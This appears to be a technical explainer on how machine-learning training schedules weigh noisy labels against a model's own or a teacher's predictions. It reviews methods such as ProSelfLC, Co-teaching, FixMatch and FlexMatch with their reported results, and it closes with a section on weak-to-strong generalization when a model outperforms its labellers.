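Early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the wrong labels, is a crude trust schedule. If the soft target is held fixed during each step, the push on each answer's score is (1 − w) × (label − prediction), where w is the weight on the model's own prediction. This push is zero when w = 1, so stopping at epoch 40 has the same effect as keeping w at 0 for 40 epochs and then setting it to 1, provided the loss has none of the extra terms that Tanaka and colleagues added.

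Their CIFAR-10 results show how much of the benefit comes from early stopping alone. The "best epoch" is the one with the highest accuracy on images the team set aside.

| Labels replaced at random | Ordinary training, last epoch | Ordinary training, best epoch | Relabelling, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 55.3% | 85.0% | 89.8% |
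| 70% | 36.6% | 78.4% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 20.4% | 41.1% | 58.3% |

With 30% to 70% of the labels replaced, early stopping accounts for about 85% of the improvement. At 90%, it accounts for just over half. The best epoch of ordinary training is therefore a better baseline for any elaborate schedule than the last epoch, which is easy to beat. But early stopping also ends learning from the correct labels, including those on difficult pictures the network has not yet learned to classify.

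By the same formula, if the target uses the network's current soft prediction, a ramp that depends only on time amounts to a gradual early stop, because it weakens right and wrong labels equally. To favour right labels over wrong ones, the schedule needs hard answers, predictions from another model or an earlier epoch, or a weight that differs between examples.

### ProSelfLC: time multiplied by confidence

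Wang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *ProSelfLC*, gave each example its own weight:

w = global trust × local trust.

Global trust is the sigmoid curve, the same for every example at a given time. Local trust measures the confidence of the prediction on one example:

local trust = 1 − entropy of the prediction / largest possible entropy.

Entropy, −Σ prediction(k) × log prediction(k), measures how widely the prediction spreads its probability. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely.

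Late in training, global trust might be 0.9, so a confident prediction with local trust 0.9 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Early in training, with global trust at 0.1, an equally confident prediction has a weight of only 0.09. An unconfident prediction late in training, with local trust 0.1, also has a weight of 0.09. Global trust is below one half for the first half of training, so no prediction can override a label in that time, however confident it is.

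Wang and colleagues give an example with three classes. The label is the third class, [0, 0, 1], and the prediction is [0.95, 0.01, 0.04]. With w = 0.8, the target is

0.2 × [0, 0, 1] + 0.8 × [0.95, 0.01, 0.04] = [0.76, 0.008, 0.232].

The first class is now the most probable, so the prediction has overridden the label. By the entropy formula, the local trust of this prediction is 0.80, so w gets that high only at the very end of training. The override begins earlier, when w passes 0.52, because the model's lead over the labelled class is 0.91. With B = 8, the schedule crosses this threshold after 58% of training.

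The formula has no term for the noise rate p, so a confident prediction gets the same trust whether 5% or 60% of the labels are wrong. Only tuning B and the training length can adjust for this. The entropy scale also depends on the number of classes. A prediction split evenly between two classes has local trust 0 if there are only two, 0.37 if there are three and 0.85 if there are a hundred. With many classes, the formula therefore gives such a prediction almost as much local trust as a confident one.

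The team tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a 44-layer network. They compared it with constant weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and with label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the target from the label to all classes equally, regardless of the model's predictions. "Paired" errors swap the stated share of labels between two related classes in each group of five, so at most 16% of all labels are wrong. The table gives each method's final test accuracy at its best setting.

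| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Constant w | ProSelfLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 58.0% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| Random, 40% | 50.1% | 57.2% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Random, 60% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 44.8% | 47.7% |
| Paired, 20% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Paired, 30% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Paired, 40% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 67.9% |

When label errors are random, softening the targets in any way provides most of the gain over ordinary training. Label smoothing, which doesn't use the model's predictions, comes within about two points of ProSelfLC. The schedule beats a constant weight by the most when errors are paired, with a 6.9-point lead at the 40% error rate. None of the constant weights could override a label, and overrides probably matter more when mislabeled examples of a class all get the same wrong label. On Clothing1M, ProSelfLC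 reached 73.4%, compared with 72.6% for label smoothing and 71.8% for ordinary training.

To separate the effects of global trust and confidence, Wang and colleagues ran the 40% paired test with a constant weight, with global trust alone and with the product of the two factors. Accuracy was 61.0% with the constant weight and 67.9% with the product. They plotted training curves for global trust alone but didn't state its accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the 6.9-point gain comes from confidence. The Joint Optimisation experiments indirectly support using confidence. When Tanaka and colleagues randomised 70% of the labels, 97.5% of the replacement labels with a probability above 0.99 were right, compared with 53.3% of those below 0.9.

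The steepness of the ramp, set by B, usually made little difference. Values of B from 8 to 14 gave accuracies within two points at every noise rate. But with 60% random errors, B = 16 reached only 32.3%, compared with 47.7% for B = 8 and 37.9% for ordinary training. Global trust climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 in a quarter of the training run at B = 16, and in half of the run at B = 8. The team fixed the random seed, so one unlucky run may explain part of the low result. They also observed more generally that B should be smaller when labels are noisier.

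The timing of the learning-rate cut may matter as much as the trust curve. Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold halfway through training, exactly when global trust passes one half. Tanaka and colleagues had found that memorisation sets in after such a cut. ProSelfLC therefore shifts weight to the model's predictions at about the time when the labels become most harmful. A developer who changes the learning-rate schedule should expect to retune the trust schedule too.

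### Teacher annealing

The weight can also move in the opposite direction, from predictions to labels. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, called this teacher annealing. They wanted one language model to handle many tasks, and first trained a separate teacher model for each task. A student that only imitates its teachers also learns their mistakes, so its target moved gradually to the gold labels:

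target = (1 − w) × gold label + w × teacher's prediction, with w falling linearly from 1 to 0.

In the paper, λ is the label's share, so λ = 1 − w. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. The student's target for that answer starts at 0.3, reaches 0.65 halfway through training and ends at 1. With w fixed at 0.5, it would stay at 0.65. Early in training, the student gets the teacher's full list of probabilities, which carries more information than a single answer. By the end, the target no longer contains the teacher's errors.

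Clark and colleagues used BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, and GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They left out one task on which no method beat always guessing the commonest answer. The average scores, each a median of at least 20 runs, were:

| Training method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| One model per task (the teachers) | 84.0 |
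| One model for all tasks, labels only | 85.5 |
| Teachers' predictions only, w = 1 throughout | 85.5 |
| Equal mixture, w = 0.5 throughout | 85.7 |
| Teacher annealing, w from 1 to 0 | 86.0 |

Training on the teachers' predictions alone did no better than training on the labels alone. The differences between annealing and the two constant mixtures were small but statistically significant.

The student beat its teachers by 2.0 points on average, but more than three-quarters of that came from a single task with only 2,500 examples. Training on all tasks together without a teacher had already produced most of the gain on that task. On the one task with a numerical answer, the student did slightly worse than its teacher. No run increased w during training, so the comparison shows that a falling weight beats a constant one, but not whether it beats a rising one.

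Annealing needs a teacher that is already good. *Look Backward and Forward* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) trains a translation teacher and student together. The student writes each sentence from first word to last, and the teacher writes it in reverse. Only the teacher trains during an initial hold. After that, the teacher's share of the student's target is the length of the hold divided by the current step, so it is one half at twice the hold and one quarter at four times the hold. The hold was 30,000 steps for datasets of about five million sentence pairs and 1,000 steps for one of 160,000 pairs. The team chose these lengths using separate development data.

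### Which source should come last

ProSelfLC and teacher annealing shift weight in opposite directions, but both do so to give the more reliable source the most weight late in training. ProSelfLC shifts it from the labels to the model's own predictions, which start out less accurate than even noisy labels but may become more accurate. Teacher annealing shifts it from a trained teacher's predictions, which are useful from the first step, to gold labels, which are better still. The end of training matters most because a large network can fit almost any targets, and later targets can undo what it learned from earlier ones.

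When the labels are noisy and the teacher is already trained, whether to shift weight towards the labels or the teacher depends on which is more accurate. If the teacher is right on 85% of gold examples and the labels are right on 70%, annealing towards the labels would teach the student mistakes that its teacher had avoided.

The recent paper *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* shows the crossover in a reasoning model. It trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 800 mathematics problems, half of them labeled with wrong answers that the model itself was liable to give. Training used the given labels for the first few epochs, while the accuracy of the model's majority answer, the most common among its attempts at a problem, rose to more than 60%, above the labels' 50%. The method then replaced the label wherever the majority answer was stable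 and becoming more common. Majority accuracy rose above 80%, and the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.9%, compared with 35.5% for training on the noisy labels throughout. An initial phase of about five epochs worked best, because a shorter one gave too little history to judge the trend and a longer one prolonged training on wrong answers.

In the same experiments, a method that used the model's majority answers from the start, without any labels, scored 36.9%. The schedule, which starts with labels, scored five points higher when half of them were wrong. With 70% wrong, the advantage almost disappeared (37.2%), and with 90% wrong the schedule scored only 25.1%, so ignoring the labels would have been much better. The schedule did better with 50% wrong labels than with 30%, which shows that these scores vary a good deal between runs.

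A source's reliability depends on the pattern of its errors as well as their rate. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined how much each problem's label affects a language model during reinforcement learning. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to an update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest. Scattered errors therefore tend to cancel out. Randomly flipping up to 30% of gold labels left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same fraction by a shared rule destroyed it. It may be better to finish training on a source with many scattered errors than on one with fewer errors that all follow one pattern. Training on gold labels still ended ahead of training on the model's majority answers.

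Several recent schedules for language models withdraw a teacher as training proceeds. *CD4LM* (2026) trains a model that fills in many masked words at once. The model starts by learning mainly from a teacher's predictions and moves towards the original text along a cosine curve. *GIFT* (2026), which trains mathematical reasoning, keeps the teacher's loss at full strength but applies it to fewer and fewer output tokens (word fragments), until only the reward for a correct final answer remains. Its preliminary tests removed the teacher at step 50, 78 or 90, but did not keep the total amount of teaching equal, so differences in the results could come from the shape of the curve or from longer exposure to the teacher.

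Other schedules give the teacher more weight over time. In *DuoLM* (2026), a system for personalised recommendations, the teacher's weight rises linearly to a chosen final value and then stays there. A label here records what a user picked and gives little information about the alternatives, which the teacher also scores. *Dist2ill* (2025) aims to train a student that reproduces a teacher's uncertainty. Training starts with the single best answer and then moves to the teacher's whole distribution, because starting with the full probabilities can be unstable. The shift ends before training does so that the student has time to settle on the final target. Even if the label is always right, the teacher is the better source for this purpose because a label contains no information about uncertainty.

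Some schedules change a probability or a threshold instead of a weight. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) describes a multilingual speech model that chooses a language-specific component using the language label at first and its own guess later. The probability of using the label falls from 1 to 0 by the halfway point of training. In *CA-OPD* (2026), a student model writes an output token by token, and the teacher replaces any token to which it assigns a probability below a threshold. The threshold is 0.50 for the first tenth of training and then falls to 0.25, so the student gradually keeps more of its own tokens. The auxiliary confidence loss, which is for students more capable than their labellers, also has a warm-up.

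### Choosing the length and final weight without clean labels

Most published schedules depend to some extent on clean data. Wang and colleagues tuned B and the length of training on a trusted fifth of the training images, about 10,000 in CIFAR-100. A developer with that many clean labels could also train on them.

Held-out noisy labels can do much of this work if the errors are random. If a model's true accuracy is a, there are c classes and wrong labels are spread evenly, the model agrees with the held-out labels at a rate of

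agreement = a(1 − p) + (1 − a) × p/(c − 1).

With ten classes and p = 0.4, true accuracies of 85% and 90% appear as agreement rates of 51.7% and 54.4%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.8, but the better schedule still has the higher agreement rate, and agreement peaks at the same epoch as accuracy. The developer can also use the formula to decide when to start the ramp. In this example the labels are 60% accurate, and the model matches that once agreement reaches 38%. As with calibration, the developer must measure agreement on examples outside the training set.

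*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) presents Label Wave, a method that chooses when to stop training without held-out data by tracking how the network's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next. The same signal could mark when to begin raising w, though this would extend the method beyond choosing a stopping point.

If the timing is uncertain, the safest plan is to keep the learning rate high and start the shift late. In the Joint Optimisation tests, starting at the first epoch scored 33 to 48 points below the best start, while starting at epoch 150 scored at most half a point below it. A late start is safe only while the learning rate is preventing memorisation. When the labels are very noisy, a long ramp is also safer than a steep one.

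The noise rate p should determine the final value of the weight w. When the model is 90% confident in "cat" but the label is "dog", the Bayesian weight is 0.36 at p = 0.05, 0.77 at p = 0.2, and 0.95 at p = 0.4. A ramp that always ends at 1 would therefore make many bad overrides on a fairly clean dataset. A developer who cannot estimate p can prevent all overrides by capping w at 0.5. In the ProSelfLC experiments, constant weights of at most 0.5 came within 0.3 points of the full schedule with 40% random errors, but fell 6.9 points short with 40% paired errors.

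None of these methods reveals a mistake that the labels and the network share. Tanaka and colleagues tested this with labels made by grouping images by a pretrained network's features. Only 62.5% of these labels were right, yet the network fitted them more easily than a set with fewer errors, all of them random, and relabelling corrected too few of the errors. Even 400 gold labels would help, since accuracy measured on them has a standard error of at most 2.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse like the one at B = 16, but not to choose between B = 8 and B = 14.

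## Which individual labels to override

A schedule that depends only on time treats every label alike, although most labels are usually right. To override only the wrong ones, a method has to identify them, normally without human checks. The two main clues are a high loss on the given label and high confidence in a different answer.

### Keep, down-weight, drop or relabel

A developer who doubts a label has four options. Keeping it leaves the target unchanged. Down-weighting multiplies the example's loss by a number below 1, so the label affects the model less, and dropping the example multiplies its loss by zero. Relabelling is the only option that overrides the label, because it gives the model's answer most or all of the weight in the target.

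The choice between relabelling a picture and dropping it depends on how likely the model's answer is to be right, as well as how likely the label is to be wrong. In a dataset with a hundred classes, a model might give a picture's label, "shrew", a probability of 1% and its own top answer, "mouse", only 30%. The label is suspect, but "mouse" is probably wrong too, so dropping the picture is safer than relabelling it. Dropping also suits pictures from image search that show something outside the list of classes.

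A model learns nothing from a picture whose label is dropped. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that learns separate weights for each label and each prediction, and compared it with one that only reweights the labels. With half the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong, using the predictions as well raised accuracy by 8.9 points.

Replacing a label with the model's current soft prediction has the same effect as dropping the example, so the replacement has to be a hard label or come from another model or a different view of the same image.

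### Small losses

An example's loss is 0.05 when the model gives its label a probability of 95%, and 3.0 when that probability is 5%. Since networks usually fit correct labels first, wrong labels tend to have higher losses early in training.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained networks only on the examples with the smallest losses in each batch. The share they kept in epoch T was

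share kept = 1 − p × min(T/10, 1),

where p is the noise rate. If p is 0.2, the method keeps 98% of each batch in the first epoch, 90% in the fifth and 80% from the tenth onwards. It drops few examples at the start because a fresh network's losses reveal little about the labels, and the network has not yet begun to memorise them.

The method trains two networks side by side. Each one selects the examples in the batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the other trains on them. If a network trained on its own selection, learning from a wrong label would lower that example's loss and make the network more likely to select it again. Two networks with different random starting points make partly different mistakes, so each filters out some of the other's.

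The table shows average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten of 200 epochs. In the "paired" case, all mislabeled examples from a class have the same wrong label. The single-network column shows results for MentorNet.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Hard bootstrapping, fixed w | Single-network selection | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
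| Random, 50% | 48.9% | 50.7% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Paired, 45% | 49.5% | 50.1% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

Co-teaching's exchange between networks helped most with paired errors. But on CIFAR-100 with 45% paired errors, Co-teaching reached only 34.8% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for ordinary training.

Han and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate, then tested drop rates above and below it on MNIST. With half the labels randomly wrong, accuracy was 75.9% when the method dropped 25% of each batch, 91.3% at 50%, 98.6% at 62.5%, and 79.4% at 75%. Dropping somewhat more than the noise rate helps because the ranking is imperfect, so dropping exactly that share leaves some wrong labels in. Handwritten digits are also very alike, so losing some correct examples does little harm. It would do more harm in a dataset where some kinds of example are scarce.

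Small-loss selection works only if the network is already fairly reliable. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) reports more stable results from training both networks normally until they converged, before they started exchanging small-loss examples. The networks used a form of dropout, which probably limited how much they memorised wrong labels during the normal training.

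### A trust weight fitted to the losses

Small-loss selection either keeps an example or drops it. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, instead used the loss to calculate a trust weight for each example. Their method, dynamic bootstrapping, repeats these steps after every epoch:

1. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss of every training example on its given label, and rescale the losses to run from 0 to 1.
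2. Fit two overlapping curves to the losses, one for correct labels (mostly low losses) and one for wrong labels (mostly high). Each is a beta distribution, whose height at loss ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(a−1) × (1 − ℓ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b set its shape.
3. For each example, calculate the probability that its loss belongs to the high-loss curve, and use that probability as w.
4. Train for another epoch with the bootstrapping loss, using each example's own w.

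The fit alternates between two calculations. It first works out how likely each loss is to belong to each curve, then adjusts the curves to match, for up to ten rounds. Beta curves suit the task better than bell curves because the losses of correct labels pile up close to zero. If s is the share of examples in the high-loss group, Bayes' rule gives

w = s × high curve(ℓ) / [s × high curve(ℓ) + (1 − s) × low curve(ℓ)].

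The fit also estimates s, so the developer does not need to know the noise rate.

Arazo and colleagues compared these weights with the fixed ones on CIFAR-10. They redrew a share of the labels at random from all ten classes, so redrawing 80% of the labels made 72% of all labels wrong. The table shows accuracy after the last epoch.

| Labels redrawn | Ordinary training | Fixed w = 0.2, hard answers | Fitted w, soft answers | Fitted w, hard answers |
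|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| 80% | 25.3% | 25.7% | 27.8% | 64.2% |

Most of this advantage disappears if ordinary training stops at its best epoch. With 50% of the labels redrawn, every method peaked at 84.8%, so the fitted weights only slowed the later decline. With 80% redrawn, the weights raised the peak from 67.8% to 71.7%. Soft answers helped little, probably because a wrong label's loss still falls slowly, and the mixture increasingly treats the label as correct as its loss falls.

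The method did much better when combined with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. With 80% of the labels redrawn, the combination ended at 86.6% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone. It also included the penalty that Tanaka and colleagues had used to stop a network from putting every image in one class, but accuracy still fell to 9.9% with 90% of the labels redrawn. With that many redrawn, a version that moved gradually from soft to hard answers and gave suspect images a smaller share of each blend reached 68.7%.

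Dynamic bootstrapping scored just over 71% on the shopping photographs of Clothing1M, about one percentage point below the relabelling method of Tanaka and colleagues. The wrong labels in Clothing1M mostly name similar-looking garments, and a pretrained network fitted them within one epoch, so their losses no longer stood out from those of correct labels.

### Confidence thresholds

Confidence-based rules use the probability the model assigns to its top answer. The best-known ones come from semi-supervised learning, where only a few training images have labels and the model labels the rest with its own answers, called pseudo-labels. A developer can apply the same rules to noisy data by treating each suspect label as missing.

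*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) used a fixed threshold of 0.95. The model first classifies a slightly shifted or flipped copy of an unlabelled image. If its top answer has a probability of at least 0.95, that answer becomes the target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. This method reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. The heavy distortion was essential. With only mild changes to both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, despite the threshold.

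A fixed confidence threshold also acts as a trust schedule, because few predictions pass it early in training and more do as the model becomes confident. Sohn and colleagues therefore saw no need to increase the weight on unlabelled images over time. Thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 did almost as well as 0.95, while low thresholds reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. They concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

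A high threshold does exclude most examples of difficult classes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold. For each class, they count the unlabelled images that the model assigns to it with more than 0.95 confidence, and divide by the count for the leading class to get a ratio r. The threshold for the class is

0.95 × r / (2 − r).

If 4,000 images pass as dogs and 2,000 as cats, r is 1 for dogs and 0.5 for cats, so the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.32. Early in training, when the images that have not yet passed outnumber those in the leading class, the method instead divides each class's count by the number of images that have not yet passed, so all thresholds start near zero and rise together.

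FlexMatch cut the error rate on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 46.4% to 39.9%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the error rate from 7.5% to 5.0% with 40 labels but made no real difference with 4,000. These figures are each run's best result during training, so they don't reflect any later decline. FlexMatch also learned much faster than FixMatch. After 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10, FlexMatch had reached 94.3% accuracy, while FixMatch had reached only 56.4% because it still classified half the classes poorly.

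FlexMatch still relies on a fixed 0.95 to do its counting. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, replaced it with a running average of the model's confidence on unlabelled images:

new threshold = λ × old threshold + (1 − λ) × average confidence in the current batch.

Here λ is a number just below 1 that keeps the average steady. The threshold starts at one divided by the number of classes and rises as the model becomes more confident. To get each class's own threshold, the method multiplies this value by the average probability the model gives that class and divides by the highest such average for any class. Compared with FlexMatch, this reduced the error rate by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 with one label per class, 13.6 points on STL-10 (a similar image dataset) with four labels per class, and 1.3 points on ImageNet with 100 labels per class.

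Part of the argument for giving each class its own threshold is a proof that a single threshold can favour some classes even if all are equally common. Suppose two classes have centres at −1 and 1 on a line, with spreads of 0.5 and 1, and the model's confidence in the second class at point x is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). A threshold of 0.95 then assigns 16% of all examples to the more spread-out class and 9% to the compact one.

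Both adaptive methods are most permissive at the start of training, when a trust schedule for noisy labels should be strictest. An early guess may be better than nothing for an unlabelled image, but for a labelled image it replaces a label that is usually more accurate. *MaskMatch* (2024) argues that FreeMatch's low starting threshold can admit wrong pseudo-labels even in semi-supervised learning, and starts its own threshold at 1. The auxiliary confidence loss, designed for students more capable than their labellers, sets its threshold to divide each batch in half. Other methods learn a trust score for each example.

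### Ten photographs

Suppose a dataset contains many photographs of cats and dogs and very few of foxes. The table shows ten of these photographs in order of loss. The labels on photographs 8 and 10 are wrong. Photograph 7 is blurred, and photograph 9 is a correctly labelled fox that the model classifies as a dog.

| Photograph | Shows | Label | Model's top answer | Loss | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
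| 1 | cat | cat | cat, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog, 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 5 | cat | cat | cat, 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog, 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 7 | cat, blurred | cat | dog, 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 8 | dog | cat | dog, 0.80 | 1.90 | 0.58 |
| 9 | fox | fox | dog, 0.88 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
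| 10 | cat | dog | cat, 0.96 | 3.51 | 1.00 |

Ten losses are too few to fit a mixture, so the last column uses curves that the full dataset might plausibly give. In this example, the largest loss in the dataset is 5, a fifth of the examples belong to the high-loss group, and the curves have a = 1 and b = 9 for correct labels and a = 3 and b = 2 for wrong ones. The formula for w then simplifies to ℓ² / [ℓ² + 3(1 − ℓ)⁷]. For the fox, ℓ is 2.30/5 = 0.46 and w is 0.84.

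No rule changes the first six labels, since the model agrees with them. For the other four, the rules give these results, with the threshold rules relabelling any photograph whose top answer passes:

| Rule | 7 (blurred cat) | 8 (wrong label) | 9 (fox) | 10 (wrong label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss, dropping 20% | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| Small loss, dropping 30% | keep | drop | drop | drop |
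| Dynamic bootstrapping, hard answers | keep | relabel | relabel | relabel |
| Fixed threshold of 0.95 | keep | keep | keep | relabel |
| FlexMatch | relabel | relabel | relabel | relabel |
| FreeMatch | keep | keep | relabel | relabel |

Only three of the ten photographs exceed 0.95, so FlexMatch's thresholds are still close to zero and it relabels all four. FreeMatch's thresholds, calculated from these photographs alone, are 0.85 for dogs and about 0.80 for cats. The fixed threshold is the only rule that keeps the fox, but it also leaves one wrong label in place.

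### Rare and difficult examples

The main weakness of these rules is that a correct label on an unusual example, such as the fox, looks much like a wrong label, because the model gives both a low probability. Per-class thresholds do not help here, because the rules use the threshold for the model's answer, "dog", rather than the one for the label.

A two-curve mixture always finds a high-loss group, even if every label is right. When Arazo and colleagues left the labels of CIFAR-100 unchanged, their combined method ended at 66.2% accuracy, against 74.4% for mixup alone. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class, the gap was only 1.8 points. A developer should therefore estimate the noise rate before using such a method.

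FlexMatch's counts cannot distinguish a class that is hard to learn, which needs a lower threshold, from one that is merely rare. FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which some digits are much more common than others. With 40 labels, the error rate was 3.8% for FixMatch and 8.2% for FlexMatch. With 1,000 labels, it was 2.0% and 6.7%. Zhang and colleagues think the imbalance is probably the cause. A rare digit's count can never match that of the most common digit, so its threshold stays low even after the model has learned it, and wrong pseudo-labels keep getting through.

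Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 pictures of common animals, 500 of them mislabelled, and 100 correctly labelled foxes. A rule that drops the 600 pictures with the highest losses might remove all 500 mislabelled pictures and all 100 foxes. If foxes are just as rare in the test set, overall accuracy would probably rise. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy separately for each class.

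One remedy is to keep the model's predictions close to the known class frequencies. When Sohn and colleagues added such a correction to FixMatch, its error rate on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels fell from about 49% to 40.1%. FreeMatch includes a related term based on a running average of the model's own predictions, so it does not assume that all classes are equally common. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the purpose of this term as preventing class collapse early in training. A running average is a weaker safeguard than known frequencies, since a model that rarely predicts foxes will have a low average for them.

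Another remedy is to show the model more examples of the classes it has learned least well. *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) combines this resampling with per-class thresholds. For loss-based rules, a developer can rank losses within each class instead of across the whole dataset, so that examples labeled "fox" are compared only with each other. This requires a separate noise rate for each class. Experts can also check a sample of the proposed overrides in each class. Fifty checks per class would estimate the share of correct overrides with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a class where most overrides are wrong.

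### Reversing a choice

A model that mistakes a fox for a dog in epoch 10 may recognise it by epoch 50, so an early override should not be permanent. Small-loss selection ranks examples again in every batch, and dynamic bootstrapping refits its curves after every epoch. Both methods need the original labels, so developers should keep them.

*Self-PU* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested reversibility directly. The method is for data where some positive examples are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. After ten epochs of warm-up, it builds a trusted set from the unlabelled examples, adding equal numbers of those the model most confidently classifies as positive and as negative. The set grows steadily, and each update removes any example on which the model's confidence has fallen.

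On a version of CIFAR-10 with vehicles as positives and animals as negatives, the reversible set gave 88.66% accuracy. A set that never released an example gave 88.27%, and the baseline with no trusted set gave 88.60%. The labels in the reversible set were more accurate, but the differences in final accuracy are no larger than the variation between runs. Self-PU's other components account for most of its improvement to 89.68%. Reversibility is also limited because training on a wrong label makes the model more confident in it and so less likely to release the example.

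Chen and colleagues also used Self-PU to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. A "patient" label is fairly reliable, but some people labelled "healthy" have undiagnosed early disease, so they kept the "patient" labels and treated every "healthy" label as missing. Accuracy was 73.3% with all labels taken as given, 76.0% with an existing method for unlabelled data and 79.5% with Self-PU. The test set had only 113 scans, so Self-PU's gain over the existing method amounts to about four more scans classified correctly.

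### Choosing a source for each question

Recent systems also choose between several teachers, example by example. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of language models that pick one answer from a list without writing out any reasoning. One of the teachers can answer either directly or, more slowly, after reasoning. If its direct answer has at least 80% confidence, the student learns from the direct probabilities. When the teacher is less sure, the student learns from the average of the probabilities before and after reasoning.

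The loss gives 30% of the weight to the dataset's answer and 70% to the teachers' probabilities, so w is 0.7. With these weights, a confident mistake shared by the teachers would override a correct label. By the formula for overrides, this happens whenever their probability for a wrong answer exceeds that for the labelled one by more than 0.43. For example, if they give a wrong answer 0.80 and the labelled answer 0.15, the target gives the wrong answer 0.56 and the labelled one about 0.41.

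To prevent this, the final training stage compares the teachers' combined answer with the label. If the teachers agree on an answer that contradicts the label, the system replaces their probabilities with a target anchored to the label. The measured benefit to the student was no larger than the variation between training runs. Allahyar and colleagues also weighted each teacher separately for each type of task, choosing the weights that best predicted the labels on held-out questions.

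The safeguard depends on the accuracy of the labels. Language models annotated some of GLiDE's data, so not all of its "gold" labels are carefully checked answers. When the teachers are right and the label is wrong, the system restores the error. Deferring to the label is still reasonable if labels are more reliable than the teachers when the two disagree. Similar routing can also assign a reply to either a human or an AI judge.

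## When the model is more capable than its labellers

A developer can usually settle a doubtful label by asking an expert to check it. That stops working once the model is better at the task than any available expert. If a model writes a million lines of code, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the program is safe to run. The reviewer's labels will probably be least reliable on the hardest programs, where the model's own judgment would be most useful.

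When a model is more capable than its labellers, nobody can supply the gold labels needed to measure how well a training method copes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore studied a substitute in which a small language model, instead of a human, labels the training data for a much larger one. Gold labels exist for these tasks, but the larger model trains without them, so they can be used to evaluate it.

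### A small model supervises a large one

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on gold labels for half of the data. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the other half become the weak labels.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

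PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 50%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0%, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Students trained on the weak labels alone (w = 0) beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the gain depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% for some pairs in which the supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, PGR on the puzzles fell as the student got larger.

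Results were worst on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This task is the closest to how assistants are trained in practice, since developers train them to produce replies that a reward model scores highly.

A student can beat its supervisor because pretraining has already given it most of the ability it needs, so the weak labels mainly specify the task. Burns and colleagues found some support for this by using gold labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the student's internal activations. Before the student had trained on the task, the classifier averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language datasets. Training the student on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from its activations, raising the classifier's accuracy to 78%, compared with 82% for a student trained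 fully on gold labels.

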